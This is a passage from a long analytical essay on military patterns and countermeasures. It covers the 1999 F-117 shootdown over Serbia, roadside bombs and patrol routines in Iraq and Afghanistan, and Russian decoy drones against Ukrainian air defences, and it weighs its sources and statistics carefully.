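The newspaper's sources and the CIA's analysts were probably both partly right. A battery commander can decide to move more often or keep his radar off without waiting for a new doctrine, but retraining an air force takes years. The CIA also thought many of Syria's problems came from a shortage of technically skilled recruits and from promoting officers for their loyalty and family connections, which new radars couldn't fix.

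According to Ivry, Syria's defense minister expected Israel to keep winning in the air and thought the next war would be fought with surface-to-surface missiles.

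## The loss of an F-117 over Serbia, 1999

On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air war against Serbia, a Serbian crew destroyed an American F-117 with a missile of decades-old Soviet design. It was the first stealth aircraft shot down in combat. Serbian air defense crews kept their radars off most of the time for fear of anti-radiation missiles. Many writers say the crew succeeded because F-117s had flown the same way every night. Some evidence supports this, but several other things also went wrong for the Americans.

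### What stealth does

Stealth weakens an aircraft's radar echo. The F-117's flat surfaces deflect most of the radar's energy away from the receiver, and its coating absorbs some of the rest. A radar can still detect the aircraft, but usually only from much closer.

A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's reflectivity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar detects an ordinary bomber at 200 km. The same radar would detect an aircraft that reflects one ten-thousandth as much at only 20 km. If two such radars stand 150 km apart, the ordinary bomber can't pass between them undetected, but the stealthy aircraft has a gap 110 km wide. Planners draw routes through these gaps, so they need to know where the radars are.

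The echo also depends on the aircraft's angle to the radar. The Los Angeles Times article *Stealth Fighter's Crash Reveals a Design's Limits* (1999) reports that even a standard banking turn made the F-117 a hundred times more reflective. In the example, a turn would raise the detection range from 20 km to about 63 km and shrink the gap to 24 km. Opening the bomb bay doors also enlarges the echo.

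The F-117's shape works less well against some older radars, which use wavelengths of a meter or more. According to Lambeth, former F-117 pilots acknowledged to the press that such radars could detect the aircraft from the side or from directly below. A defender who knows where an F-117 will pass can therefore try to position a radar to view it from one of those angles. But long-wave radars are usually too imprecise to guide a missile, so the battery still has to find the target with its fire-control radar.

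### Zelko's flight

Lieutenant Colonel Dale Zelko had flown F-117s in the 1991 Gulf War and on two of the first three nights over Serbia. In *The Unthinkable, the Unimaginable Happened*, a lecture at the U.S. Air Force's museum, he recalled that the weather on 27 March was so bad that NATO canceled every strike except those by stealth aircraft. He flew in a wave of eight F-117s.

The pilot took off from Aviano in northern Italy, crossed Slovenia and refueled over Hungary. He then flew through northern Yugoslavia and down along the Romanian border, where he turned sharply west to cross Belgrade. He bombed a command center in the city and turned northwest.

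Zelko had just leveled out when he saw two missiles come up through a low layer of cloud. The first passed close enough to shake the aircraft, and the second threw it into a violent roll. He ejected and hid in a shallow irrigation ditch while soldiers, police and villagers searched for him. American helicopters rescued him before morning.

### Inside the missile battery

Zoltán Dani commanded the battery, which used the S-125, known to NATO as the SA-3. Sandboxx's *F-35 pilot explains how an F-117 was shot down in 1999* reports that Dani learned from Syria's losses in 1982 and trained his men to pack up in less than 90 minutes. Egypt's SA-3 units had needed nine hours or more to move in 1973. NATO destroyed most of Serbia's SA-3 units during the campaign, but Dani never lost a radar to an anti-radiation missile, according to StrategyPage's *How to Take Down an F-117* (2005).

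The most detailed Serbian account is *Shooting Down the Stealth Fighter* (bmanalysis, 2024), a blog article that draws on books by Dani's deputy, Djordje Anicic. That afternoon Anicic's superiors sent him to three villages with a transmitter that imitated the battery's fire-control radar. He was to transmit for twenty minutes at each. They hoped NATO would mark three nonexistent batteries and steer its aircraft away from them, while the real battery waited without transmitting. The article gives no evidence that this changed Zelko's route.

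The battery also had a P-18, a long-wave search radar. Its screen had been blank at ranges below 60 or 70 km until the crew repaired it early that evening. At about 20:40, as Dani was handing over his shift to Anicic, three blips appeared 23 km away. One came closer, and Dani ordered the fire-control radar turned on.

The operators couldn't hold the target. After ten seconds Anicic ordered them to stop transmitting. The man at the controls didn't react, perhaps confused by having two commanders in the van, so Anicic had to shout. A second attempt failed too. On the third, a sergeant got the aircraft into his crosshairs and called for control. The battery fired two missiles, five seconds apart, at a range of 13 km.

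At 900 km/h, an aircraft flying straight toward the battery would have taken 40 seconds to cover the 10 km between the first radar blip and the launch. The battery's missile then took about 16 seconds to reach the target, and the crew had to transmit the whole time. The crew, who didn't know that the target was an F-117, estimated that an anti-radiation missile could reach them in 27 seconds.

### How far to trust the participants

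The men involved disagree about basic facts:

| | Zelko | Dani in 2005, in the Irish Examiner | Anicic's version, in bmanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Almost full | None | Moonlight |
| Sky | Low cloud | Not given | Clear |
| Missile that hit | The second | Not given | The first |
| Time from bombing to hit | About a minute and a half | Not given | Six minutes |
| Changes to the radar | Not given | A secret "innovation" | None |
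| Intercepted radio talk | Not given | Dani heard pilots discuss routes | Never reached the battery |

Dani was wrong about the moon, which was four days short of full. His interview, in the Irish Examiner's *Serbian commander used ‘innovation’ to down stealth fighter*, is also the weakest evidence about the radar, because he said only that the modification involved "electromagnetic waves." In Anicic's simpler account, the P-18's long wavelength let it detect stealth aircraft without modification.

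Anicic isn't a neutral witness either. The National Interest's *When Serbians Shot Down a U.S. Air Force F-117 in the Kosovo War* reports that veterans of the battery have challenged Dani's version and want Anicic to get more of the credit. The blog also presents its story as the only real one, which is a reason for caution. But it includes failed attempts, confused orders and a broken radar, which a writer embellishing the story would probably have left out. The blog is the best available source for what happened inside the van, and Zelko is the best source for his own flight.

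The U.S. Air Force hadn't published its findings when Lambeth wrote. He relied on press reports of American mistakes and described those mistakes as alleged.

### Evidence for repeated routes

Lambeth, citing the trade magazines *Aviation Week* and *Jane's Defence Weekly*, reports that F-117s from Aviano had flown more or less the same transit routes for four nights in a row. StrategyPage also says NATO often reused routes, but gives no source. NATO's supreme commander had banned flights over Bosnia, which lies between Italy and Serbia, to avoid endangering the 1995 peace agreement there. The ban can't have covered every NATO aircraft, because the tanker that answered Zelko's distress call was over Bosnia, but it left strike aircraft with fewer routes into Serbia.

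Two weeks after the loss, Deseret News' *Tactics and Luck Likely Brought Down Stealth Fighter* described the preliminary conclusions of a secret Air Force inquiry. Officials suspected that spies in Italy had watched the F-117s take off and that the Serbs had estimated the flight time across the Adriatic to Belgrade. Radar crews would then have known when to look. Lambeth's summary of the inquiry appears to rest on the same newspaper reporting, so the two count as one source. The theory also conflicts with Zelko's route, which passed over Slovenia and Hungary, not across the Adriatic.

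Anicic's version is better evidence for regular timing than for a regular route. Air raid alarms had usually sounded at about 20:00 on the first nights, and the brigade ordered the battery to full readiness before Zelko arrived. According to the blog, NATO bombers were also coming in through Hungarian and Romanian airspace, roughly as Zelko did, but the idea that the Serbs had discovered a pattern in the flight paths is largely a myth. In this account, two officers were chatting through a shift change, so they don't seem to have been waiting for an aircraft at a place they had predicted.

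A repeated approach would not fully explain the loss, because Lambeth's claim is about the route into Yugoslavia, and the missile hit Zelko after he had bombed his target and turned for home. The approach could still have mattered if the Serbs detected the F-117s early and warned the batteries. According to the blog, a Serbian listening unit identified at least five F-117s that evening, partly because tanker crews and patrol pilots were careless on the radio. The unit told the operations center at 19:58, but nobody told the missile batteries. Dani's crew first heard about the approaching aircraft from radio amateurs.

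The F-117s probably repeated their transit routes, and their timing was fairly regular. This helped the Serbs have a crew ready at the right hour, but there is no good evidence that it let the crew predict where Zelko would be. The Serbian battery, which had the older weapon, could move, had stayed silent and had false signals coming from three other places that day. The Americans had a far better aircraft, but political limits on airspace made it hard for them to vary how they used it.

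### Jamming, intelligence, weather and luck

An EA-6B jamming aircraft was supporting the F-117s, but Lambeth reports that it was allegedly 80 to 100 miles away and poorly aligned with the Serbian radars. Secrecy may partly explain its position. Lambeth's *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), the book behind his article, says that jamming crews normally got only a block of time and a rough area for stealth aircraft, not the exact route. This reduced the risk of a leak but kept the crews from choosing the best position to protect the aircraft.

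The National Interest's *The Amazing Story of How a Stealth Fighter Was Shot Down* gives the popular version, in which Dani felt safe switching on his radar a third time because spies in Italy had seen no jamming aircraft take off. This conflicts with Lambeth's account of a distant jamming aircraft. The article also says Dani found the F-117 with its bomb bay doors open, but Zelko said he had dropped his bombs well before the missiles were launched.

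F-16CJs carrying anti-radiation missiles might have kept the battery from transmitting, but according to Lambeth, NATO had recalled them before the shootdown. Zelko remembers four of them in the air that night, helping to start the rescue, so they may have left the area without landing. NATO may have recalled them because of the weather, since it had canceled the other strikes they would have escorted. Their absence made the battery's third attempt safer than its crew realized, and Anicic was already cutting transmissions short as though the F-16CJs were there.

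The failure to find the battery seems more important. American intelligence aircraft reportedly couldn't track three or four Serbian batteries that kept moving. According to one unconfirmed report, an RC-135, which detects radar signals, hadn't located Dani's battery and might not have passed on warnings promptly. General Richard Hawley, who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said that when many threats haven't been located, "you are at risk even in a stealth airplane."

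Luck helped, and one senior American officer told the press that whoever fired had "won the lotto." If the crew hadn't repaired the P-18 that evening, they would not have seen an aircraft at 23 km. Zelko was also turning shortly before he saw the missiles, so his aircraft may have been banking, which would have made its radar echo much larger, while the operators were searching for it.

The shootdown wasn't only luck. Lambeth mentions that an SA-3 lightly damaged another F-117 later in the campaign, and bmanalysis credits Dani's unit with that hit too. Dani also told the Irish Examiner that his regiment shot down the F-16 that was NATO's only other loss to Serbian fire. But the Serbian listening unit counted 279 F-117 flights during the war, and only one ended in a loss. The Serbs had not found a dependable way to defeat stealth, though later flights might have been safer because the Americans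 became more careful.

The battery's unknown position and the turn probably explain more of the loss than the repeated routes do. They also suggest a failure of planning more than a failure of the aircraft. Zelko's route was safe only if American intelligence had found every battery along it, and Dani had made that very difficult.

### What the Americans changed

CBS News' *F-117* (1999) reported that the Pentagon immediately suspended F-117 missions. Its unnamed source said that three early-warning radars had tracked Zelko and passed his position to the battery. Two days later a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft found the radars, Navy ships destroyed them with cruise missiles, and the F-117s resumed flying. Lambeth also mentions three low-frequency radars, which he says had survived because American aircraft had bombed the wrong points at their sites.

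If Anicic is right that the battery's own P-18 found the aircraft, destroying the other three radars didn't remove the immediate cause of the loss. CBS describes the response only in terms of radars and doesn't mention new routes.

The Air Force remained confident in stealth. For the first 58 days of the war, it and its allies sent only F-117s and the newer B-2 bombers against targets in downtown Belgrade, according to *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*. Clouds interfered with the F-117s' laser-guided bombs and caused dozens of misses, but B-2s could bomb through cloud with satellite-guided weapons.

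B-2 crews could also receive new targets in flight, and on one mission they destroyed two SA-3 sites that planners had assigned only a few hours earlier. They still lacked a direct satellite link to intelligence agencies. Such a link could have let them change course when a new battery appeared, which would have addressed Zelko's problem more directly than removing a few known radars.

The Air Force concentrated on suppressing air defenses. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported plans to improve the F-16CJ, work jointly with the Navy and change tactics. Lambeth blamed both of NATO's losses on failures to detect threats in time and keep pilots away from them, and thought the neglect went back years. In August 1990, half of the jamming pods the Air Force was preparing to send to the Gulf needed calibration or repair, and it later made its electronic warfare exercises less demanding.

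## Roadside bombs and patrol patterns in Iraq and Afghanistan

NATO's F-117s repeated their routes into Serbia partly because political limits left few others. Ground troops in Iraq and Afghanistan often had even less choice, since they had to use a small number of roads in full view of residents. After invading Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, the United States and its allies fought insurgents whose most damaging weapon was the improvised explosive device (IED), a homemade bomb. Jason Shell, a US Navy bomb-disposal officer, writes in War on the Rocks' *How the IED Won* that IEDs caused 60 percent of American deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan, more than 3,500 in all.

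### Why patrols become regular

A fixed base needs fuel, food and water every week, so trucks have to reach it. Patrols have to leave and come back, and in much of rural Afghanistan few roads could carry heavy vehicles. Guard shifts and meetings with local officials also follow timetables. Commanders can change the time of a supply run more easily than they can do without it.

Route clearance, which means searching a road for bombs so that others can use it, is especially repetitive because insurgents can return once the searchers have left. The House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008) notes that coalition forces put great effort into searching and securing roads because they had no reliable way to detect the bombs.

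Better protection could also make movement more regular. Crews in heavily armored MRAP trucks were more likely to survive an explosion but had fewer roads to choose from. *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, 2011) reports that after the United States moved its MRAPs to Afghanistan, coalition forces there began to move as they had in Iraq, slowly and along certain corridors.

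### What insurgents watched

Insurgents studied these routines, and coalition troops sometimes caught them doing so. *Rebel Capacity, Intelligence Gathering, and Combat Tactics* (Sonin and Wright, 2024) uses declassified US military records from Afghanistan for 2006 to 2014, which include reports of suspected insurgents watching troops enter and leave bases, change guard and go on patrol. In 2006, coalition and Afghan forces detected such surveillance in 70 of the country's 398 districts. The true number was probably higher, because careful observers are hard to tell apart from other people beside a road.

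Insurgents could also benefit from learning how troops reacted to a bomb. After an explosion, soldiers have to treat the wounded, secure the area and wait for help, so they are likely to stay nearby. The *Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization Annual Report FY 2008* (2008), from the Pentagon agency responsible for countering IEDs, describes Afghan insurgents starting an attack with a bomb and continuing it as an ambush with conventional weapons. This would make sense if the insurgents expected the patrol to halt, though the agency doesn't say how closely they had studied the halt.

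Insurgents also left fake bombs. Sonin and Wright suggest that the insurgents may have wanted to learn how troops moved and responded, or to draw soldiers to one place before attacking another. If they wanted to learn how troops responded, the fakes were a form of probing, like some of the ferret flights along the Soviet border. But the records don't show why insurgents left any particular fake, and the military removed its written descriptions of new insurgent tactics before releasing the data. The public evidence that insurgents exploited standard responses is therefore weaker than the evidence that they watched patrols.

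### The number of bombs and the share found

JIEDDO reported opposite trends in the two wars. With 2006 set at 100, its figures work out as follows:

| | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, IED incidents in September | 100 | 67 | 22 |
| Iraq, coalition casualties from IEDs in September | 100 | 56 | 9 |
| Afghanistan, IED incidents in the fiscal year | 100 | 160 | 200 |

Even after this decline, IEDs accounted for almost 40 percent of attacks on coalition forces in Iraq in 2008, according to *Warfighter Support* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Afghan insurgents had relied mainly on guns, rockets and mortars until early 2008. That August, 350 IED incidents made up about 75 percent of their attacks. In August 2009, 554 IEDs exploded, killing 55 coalition troops and wounding 333, according to *Pentagon Report Shows Huge Jump in IED Attacks in Afghanistan* (2010).

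Early in both wars, troops found and cleared about 40 percent of the bombs before they exploded. In 2008, JIEDDO's director, Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, put the share in Iraq at about half, in remarks published by DVIDS, a US military news service. Shell gives 60 percent for the end of 2011. An improvement from 40 to 60 percent means that troops miss a third fewer bombs, but insurgents can offset it by using 50 percent more. In Afghanistan, the number of incidents had already doubled between 2006 and 2008.

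### Whether watching made attacks more effective

Sonin and Wright begin with a Colonel Blotto game, a standard model in which two sides divide limited forces among several targets. The government can defend only some targets. If it always defended the same ones, the rebels would attack the others, so its best strategy is to choose at random. Sonin and Wright extend the game by letting the rebels observe each target, imperfectly, after the government has chosen which ones to defend.

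In the model, choosing which roads to protect at random helps troops less when rebels can observe the roads. If troops can protect five roads out of ten, rebels with no information will pick an unprotected road half the time. If rebels can judge each road correctly 80 percent of the time, about four in five of the roads that look unprotected will be. Random choice keeps rebels from predicting this week's protection from last week's, but they can still see what is there today. The model also predicts that better-informed rebels will concentrate their attacks on fewer targets.

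To test the model, Sonin and Wright needed to measure changes in rebel strength that the fighting hadn't caused. Because the Taliban taxed opium farmers, the researchers used weather and soil to estimate how well poppies would grow in each district each year. They adjusted these estimates for likely prices and compared them with the attacks that followed the harvest. They then checked whether a good opium year had a larger effect in the 70 districts where troops had detected surveillance in 2006.

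The estimated effect of a good opium year on IED explosions was about four times as large in districts with surveillance as elsewhere. The effect was nearly five times as large for attacks on several targets at once, and about three times as large for fake bombs. A good opium year also brought more attacks that killed or wounded coalition troops in the districts with surveillance, while elsewhere the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

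Attacks in the districts with surveillance also became more concentrated in place and time of day, as the model predicts. But once Sonin and Wright controlled for fixed differences between districts, both results were significant only at the 10 percent level. The weaker result for timing matters because the timing of attacks was more prominent in an earlier version of the study, *Rebel Capacity and Combat Tactics*.

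These findings suggest that money helped the insurgents more where they also had information, but other differences between districts could explain the pattern. Insurgents may have watched bases mainly where they were already well organized, or where there were more troops to watch. Adding controls for terrain, ethnicity and earlier Taliban rule left the results largely unchanged, which makes such explanations less likely without ruling them out. The study also did not measure how regular the patrols were, so it can't establish that irregular patrols suffered less.

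### The intervals between fatal days

Johnson and colleagues looked for learning in the dates on which insurgents killed coalition troops. They counted a day as fatal for a province if at least one coalition soldier died there from hostile action, and fitted the intervals between fatal days to the formula

τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

Here τ₁ is the interval between the first two fatal days, τₙ is the nth interval, and b describes how quickly the intervals shrink. If the first interval is 100 days and b is 0.5, the fourth is 50 days and the twenty-fifth is 20. Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* explains that similar curves describe how groups get faster at building airplanes or performing surgery.

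Johnson and colleagues explain the curve as an arms race in which the insurgents sometimes get ahead. They treat the insurgents' lead as a random walk, which grows or shrinks by one step with each coin toss, so its typical size grows with the square root of the number of tosses. If fatal days become more frequent in proportion to the lead, b should be about 0.5, and the values for individual provinces were scattered around that number. About half the provinces had too few fatal days to fit a curve. They suggest that the military was ahead in those provinces, since a random walk would put it ahead in about half of them overall.

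They also found that b tended to be larger where the first interval was longer. A straight line, b = 0.91 log₁₀ τ₁ − 1.25, fitted the provinces closely, with an R² of 0.9. They could predict later fatal days in Kandahar, Kabul and Farah surprisingly well, sometimes years ahead, using only the first interval.

Chance may explain part of this relation. If the relation held exactly, the curves for all provinces would cross at the same point, an interval of about 24 days around the thirteenth fatal day. If a province's first interval is very long, its later intervals have to shorten steeply to reach that point, and some first intervals will be unusually long by chance alone.

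Intervals can also shrink because more troops are going on more patrols. Johnson and colleagues argue that troop increases fit the pattern poorly, but their data include only the dates of deaths, not the number of patrols. Even if insurgents were learning, the dates can't show whether they had learned patrol schedules or become better at fighting in general.

In *Insurgent Learning* (2020), Trebbi, Weese and colleagues used records of individual IED explosions in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014. They modeled a war in which both sides develop new technology, and they interpret their results as consistent with insurgent learning. Because their model is about technology, it is more directly relevant to jammers and armor than to patrol routes.

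### Jammers, armor and local information

By late 2008 JIEDDO had supplied more than 37,000 jammers, which block radio signals, and the military wanted one on every American vehicle that left a base. The jammers' benefit is hard to measure. The House Armed Services Committee pointed out that when a jammer works, the troops may never know there was a bomb, and the bomb stays in place and can hurt someone else. The military also had to update the jammers as insurgents changed their methods.

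The evidence for armor is somewhat better. In JIEDDO's figures for Iraq, casualties per IED incident fell by about half between September 2007 and September 2008. According to Shell, armor and jammers together raised the number of IED attacks per casualty from five to 20 over the whole war in Iraq. In Afghanistan that number fell from 14 to 11 through 2010, although the Pentagon's figures suggest some improvement between the summers of 2009 and 2010, when many more armored vehicles were arriving.

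Armored vehicles couldn't protect soldiers on foot. According to a study quoted in Common Dreams' *How the US Quietly Lost the IED War in Afghanistan* (2012), IED attacks on foot patrols caused 88 percent of the 194 amputations it examined from 2010 and early 2011.

Armor was also expensive. The Pentagon had devoted $22.7 billion to MRAPs by the end of fiscal year 2009, according to GAO, in addition to more than $16 billion that Congress had given JIEDDO. Shell writes that a $265 bomb could disable a $525,000 vehicle. This comparison doesn't account for the crew, who often survived, but it helps explain why insurgents had little reason to give up the weapon.

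Information from local people may have mattered more than any equipment. Metz said that the Sons of Iraq, Sunni groups that had turned against the insurgency, were especially helpful in reporting bomb locations. In Afghanistan, local people reported fewer than 5 percent of the bombs. IED attacks in Iraq began to fall sharply in June 2007, as more Sunni tribes were joining the American side.

Extra American troops had been arriving in Iraq for several months by then, and JIEDDO also credits stronger Iraqi forces and a ceasefire by the Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr. Because these changes overlapped, it is hard to say how much jammers, armor or better surveillance contributed. The House committee found that the statistics JIEDDO used to claim success didn't accurately reflect its performance.

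### Why troops couldn't simply vary their routes

Varying routes and times is the obvious precaution for a patrol, but there is little public evidence on how much it helped. The benefit of varying routes depends on how many exist. If two roads lead to an outpost and a convoy commander picks one at random before each trip, he has an 87.5 percent chance of using any given road at least once in three trips. With four roads, the chance is still 58 percent. Varying the hour helps against an ambush party that can't stay long, but it helps less against an IED, which Shell calls "a weapon that waits," because the bomb can stay in place until a convoy comes.

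Johnson and colleagues argued that insurgents couldn't easily escape a published pattern, and compared them to commuters at rush hour. Many commuters drive into a jam they know about because their working hours are fixed and there are few direct roads. The analogy applies at least as well to supply convoys.

Troops sometimes left the roads and drove across farmers' crops, which probably annoyed the people whose information the troops needed. Foot patrols made detours around empty intersections. Detours and metal detectors slowed the patrols down.

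The mission also limited patrols' choice of routes. American strategy in Afghanistan called for soldiers to spend time among the population, so patrols had to go where the villagers were. IED casualties rose sharply when the surge of troops brought more foot patrols. In 2012 the coalition reduced its own exposure, largely by putting Afghan forces in the lead and handing them the patrols. Its IED casualties then fell, but IED attacks on Afghan forces rose by 124 percent that year, according to War on the Rocks.

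### How the insurgents' own habits exposed them

The insurgents had routines as well. Most Afghan farmers harvested opium between April and June. Taliban commanders and experienced fighters returned from Pakistan in June to tax the crop, and the fighting season usually lasted until September. Coalition commanders could therefore expect more attacks every summer, but the seasonal pattern was little help in predicting where they would happen. The clustering that Sonin and Wright found was potentially more useful, because an insurgent group that keeps attacking at the same places and hours gives its opponents an idea of where and when to look.

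At first the coalition made limited use of such habits. Jammers and armor protected against bombs already in place, but the House committee concluded that they left the people responsible "virtually untouched." Several experts had recommended early on that the military target the bomb-making networks instead, but its first attempts were slow and erratic.

In 2008, investigators traced electronic bomb parts to Sea Sun, an Iraqi company that served as a front for al-Qaeda in Iraq. After the coalition detained several Sea Sun members, its troops saw far fewer bombs with those parts, according to JIEDDO. Relying on one company had made the insurgents easier to disrupt, though they could presumably look for another supplier.

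Analysts also took biometric traces, such as fingerprints, from recovered devices and combined them with other intelligence to identify the people involved. A bomb found intact could help troops find its maker, who was likely to make more. Over 18 months in Iraq, operations that drew on this work killed or captured 691 people whom the military considered high-value targets. Shell thinks these raids gave American troops the advantage of choosing when to fight, but he finds it difficult to separate their effect from that of the extra troops and the tribes' change of sides during the same period.

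## Drones and decoys against air defenses in Ukraine and the Middle East

Russia began mixing large numbers of cheap decoys into its drone attacks on Ukraine in the summer of 2024. Syrian and Iraqi missile crews had faced most of the decoys used against them in a day or two of fighting, with almost no time to study them. Ukrainian crews see Russian decoys almost every night and have had time to study them, but Russia has had just as long to watch how the Ukrainians respond.

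Russia's main long-range attack drone is the Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136, a slow propeller aircraft that usually carries about 50 kg of explosives. A November 2024 Associated Press investigation reported that Russia came up with a plan to use decoys in late 2022. An unnamed person familiar with Russian drone production said the aim was "complete uncertainty," so that a Ukrainian crew would not know whether it was firing at a weapon or at "essentially a foam toy."

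### Drawing fire, finding positions and recording losses

A cheap drone can weaken an air defense in three ways. The simplest is to draw fire, because a crew that shoots at a decoy uses up ammunition and time. The Associated Press reports that in October 2024 the Russian newspaper Izvestia said decoys made the Ukrainians waste ammunition before the armed Shaheds arrived. Izvestia's account is useful because most other descriptions of the decoys come from Ukraine.

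A cheap drone can also find the defenders. Andriy Cherniak, a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence, told Reuters in July 2024 that Russia had used two new types of foam and plywood drone in five attacks over two or three weeks, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s intel tells of Russia’s drones used to locate air defenses*. One type carried a camera and a Ukrainian SIM card and sent back pictures of the positions of Ukraine's mobile gun teams. The other carried little or no explosive, but the Ukrainians still had to shoot it down, and their fire revealed their positions. Cherniak thought each drone probably cost as little as $10,000. The drones had no crew aboard, whereas the American ferret crews who provoked Soviet defenses had risked death or prison.

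The third use is to record what happens to other drones. Ukrainian military intelligence says that the Gerbera, the most common decoy, can record hits by attack drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia uses cheap decoy drones to overload Ukraine's air defense*. Russian engineers also sometimes receive live data from a drone until the Ukrainians jam it or shoot it down, or it runs out of fuel, so they can see roughly where they lost it. By mapping enough of these last positions, a planner could see which routes were dangerous. Bomber Command's scientists had to work this out from loss records and the reports of crews who came home.

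Cherniak's statement is the most direct evidence that Russia deliberately probes Ukrainian defenses, but he speaks for one side in the war. Captured equipment supports him, since a drone meant only to waste ammunition would not need cameras or radio modems. According to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), Russia has fitted Gerberas with both, and Ukrainian forces intercepted one with two cameras for spotting interceptor drones.

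The decoys' equipment doesn't show how Russia used the pictures. The evidence would have to be a case in which Russia rerouted a raid or struck a gun team because of a decoy's pictures. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Gerbera drones take new role as drone carriers, ISW says* (2026) comes closest. It reports that Russian reconnaissance with carrier drones, which release smaller drones in flight, helps Russia strike air defense systems and missile launchers precisely, but it describes no individual strike. The public figures on launches and decoys don't show this either, because they are evidence of saturation and would be the same if no decoy had ever carried a camera.

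### Gerbera and Parody

The Parody is the simpler of the two main decoys. It is much smaller and cheaper than a Geran and has no warhead, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine says Russia deploys decoy drones with foreign-made details* (2024), but it carries a Luneburg lens. This ball focuses an incoming radar beam onto a reflective patch on its far side, which sends the beam back toward its source. The lens can give a small drone as strong an echo as a much larger aircraft.

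Ukrainian radar operators see a drone only as "a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude, air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat told the Associated Press. A Ukrainian soldier who shoots at drones with portable missiles said his unit can't tell what kind it has hit until the wreckage is on the ground. One drone he shot down was full of rags and foam.

Russia had tried a cruder version of the idea in early 2023, when it hung radar reflectors from balloons. According to H I Sutton's *Ukraine Decoy UAV*, these attempts mostly failed. The Parody has lasted longer, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses Parodiya decoy drones again during attack on Kyiv Oblast* (2026) reports that Russia was still sending it over the Kyiv region in May 2026.

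The Gerbera resembles a small Shahed and is made of plywood and foam. Russia builds it in the Alabuga economic zone, about 1,000 km east of Moscow, using a Chinese design and many Chinese parts. It can fly 300 to 600 km. In Euromaidan Press' *Russian Armed Forces increasingly deploy unidentified drones alongside Shaheds*, Ihnat described three versions, for electronic reconnaissance, attack and deception.

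Some of Russia's Gerbera drones carry several kilograms of explosives, so a gunner who recognizes a Gerbera cannot safely ignore it to save ammunition for a Shahed. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *WAR & SANCTIONS* (2025) describes another small drone that Russia uses for reconnaissance and as a decoy, and that can carry a warhead of up to 15 kg. Russia needs to arm only a few drones of a given type to make it dangerous to let any of them pass.

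A Gerbera armed with 5 kg of explosives is still a less important target than a Shahed, which usually carries ten times as much. A crew that can see both and has ammunition for only one should shoot at the Shahed. But crews can tell the two apart only at close range, and often can't at night.

### The cost of not knowing

Russia launched 5,131 long-range drones in December 2025. In *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XII*, the data analyst Marcus Welsch estimates that 38 percent were decoys and that Ukraine intercepted 81 percent of all the drones, decoys included. If the defenders can't tell decoys from armed drones and fire equally at both, they use 38 of every 100 shots on decoys.

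Russia pays little to draw those wasted shots. An armed drone costs an estimated $50,000, while Ukrainian intelligence says a Gerbera costs about $5,000. Adding 38 Gerberas to 62 armed drones would raise the cost of a raid by 6 percent and the number of targets by 61 percent. At Cherniak's price of $10,000 per Gerbera, the cost would rise by 12 percent.

The decoys also make the interception rate harder to interpret. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 886 hits that month and 3,065 armed drones, which implies that 40 percent of the drones launched were decoys. Ukraine stopped about 83 percent of the armed drones if decoys got through equally often, but only 71 percent if armed drones scored all 886 hits. The lower figure is probably closer, since a decoy without explosives can hardly count as a hit, but some armed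 Gerberas may be among the hits.

(Welsch counts 987 drones that Ukraine failed to intercept, about a hundred more than Anokhin's hits. Most of the gap probably consists of drones that got through and missed, which Anokhin's table appears to include among the interceptions.)

Welsch and Anokhin agree closely, but both rely on official Ukrainian figures, so their agreement doesn't confirm them. The number of decoys is especially uncertain. If radar can't identify a decoy in flight, the air force presumably estimates the number from wreckage. Ukraine began publishing approximate figures for armed drones only in September 2025.

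Figures from inside Russia are no more reliable. An anonymous source told the Associated Press in 2024 that the Alabuga plant was making about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day, or about 300 armed drones a month. But Russia launched at least 1,889 drones that October. If half were armed, it used more than 900 that month, so it must have had large stocks or other suppliers, or the source's figure was too low.

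### Larger raids, fewer hits

In December 2025, Russia's drones did worst in its largest raids on Ukraine, so saturation did not work that month as it had for British bombers in the Second World War. Those bombers were safer in a large stream because German night fighters could attempt only so many interceptions.

Anokhin gives launches and hits for four massive attacks that month, on the nights of the 5th, 12th, 22nd and 26th. Subtracting them from his monthly totals gives the figures for all the other attacks:

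| December 2025 | Four massive attacks | All other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Drones launched | 2,267 | 2,864 |
| Armed drones (approximate) | 1,270 | 1,795 |
| Share of decoys | 44% | 37% |
| Hits | 172 | 714 |
| Hits per 100 drones | 7.6 | 24.9 |
| Hits per 100 armed drones | 13.5 | 39.8 |

Decoys explain only a little of the difference. Even among armed drones, those in the smaller attacks hit about three times as often.

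Distance probably explains more. Anokhin notes that many successful strikes hit places near the front or the Ukrainian border, such as Kharkiv, Sumy and Odesa, where drones have a short flight. In the massive attacks, many drones flew deep into the country and passed more gun teams, jammers and aircraft. They also spread out over much of Ukraine, which gave more defenders a chance to fire than when the British bomber stream crossed a few air-defense boxes in a narrow line.

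Anokhin thinks the drones in a massive attack serve mainly to exhaust Ukraine's defenses so that much more expensive missiles get through. This is plausible, but the monthly figures are not enough to confirm or refute it. Between November and December, Ukraine's interception rate rose from 80 to 85 percent for cruise missiles and fell from about 30 to 25 percent for ballistic missiles. Decoys could hardly have caused that fall, because Ukraine relies on the American Patriot system against ballistic missiles and has little reason to use Patriot missiles on drones. A better test would compare missile interceptions on nights with many drones and nights with few.

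Russian drones became more successful during 2025. By Anokhin's count, 2.6 percent of them hit something in February and 18.7 percent in October. He attributes the increase mainly to the constant large number of drones. But the hit rate rose from 9 percent in March to 16.5 percent in August, although Russia launched about 4,200 drones in each of those months, so something besides the number of drones had changed. Anokhin also mentions antennas that resist jamming, and cameras and modems that let an operator steer the drone around defenses.

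### The shift to jets

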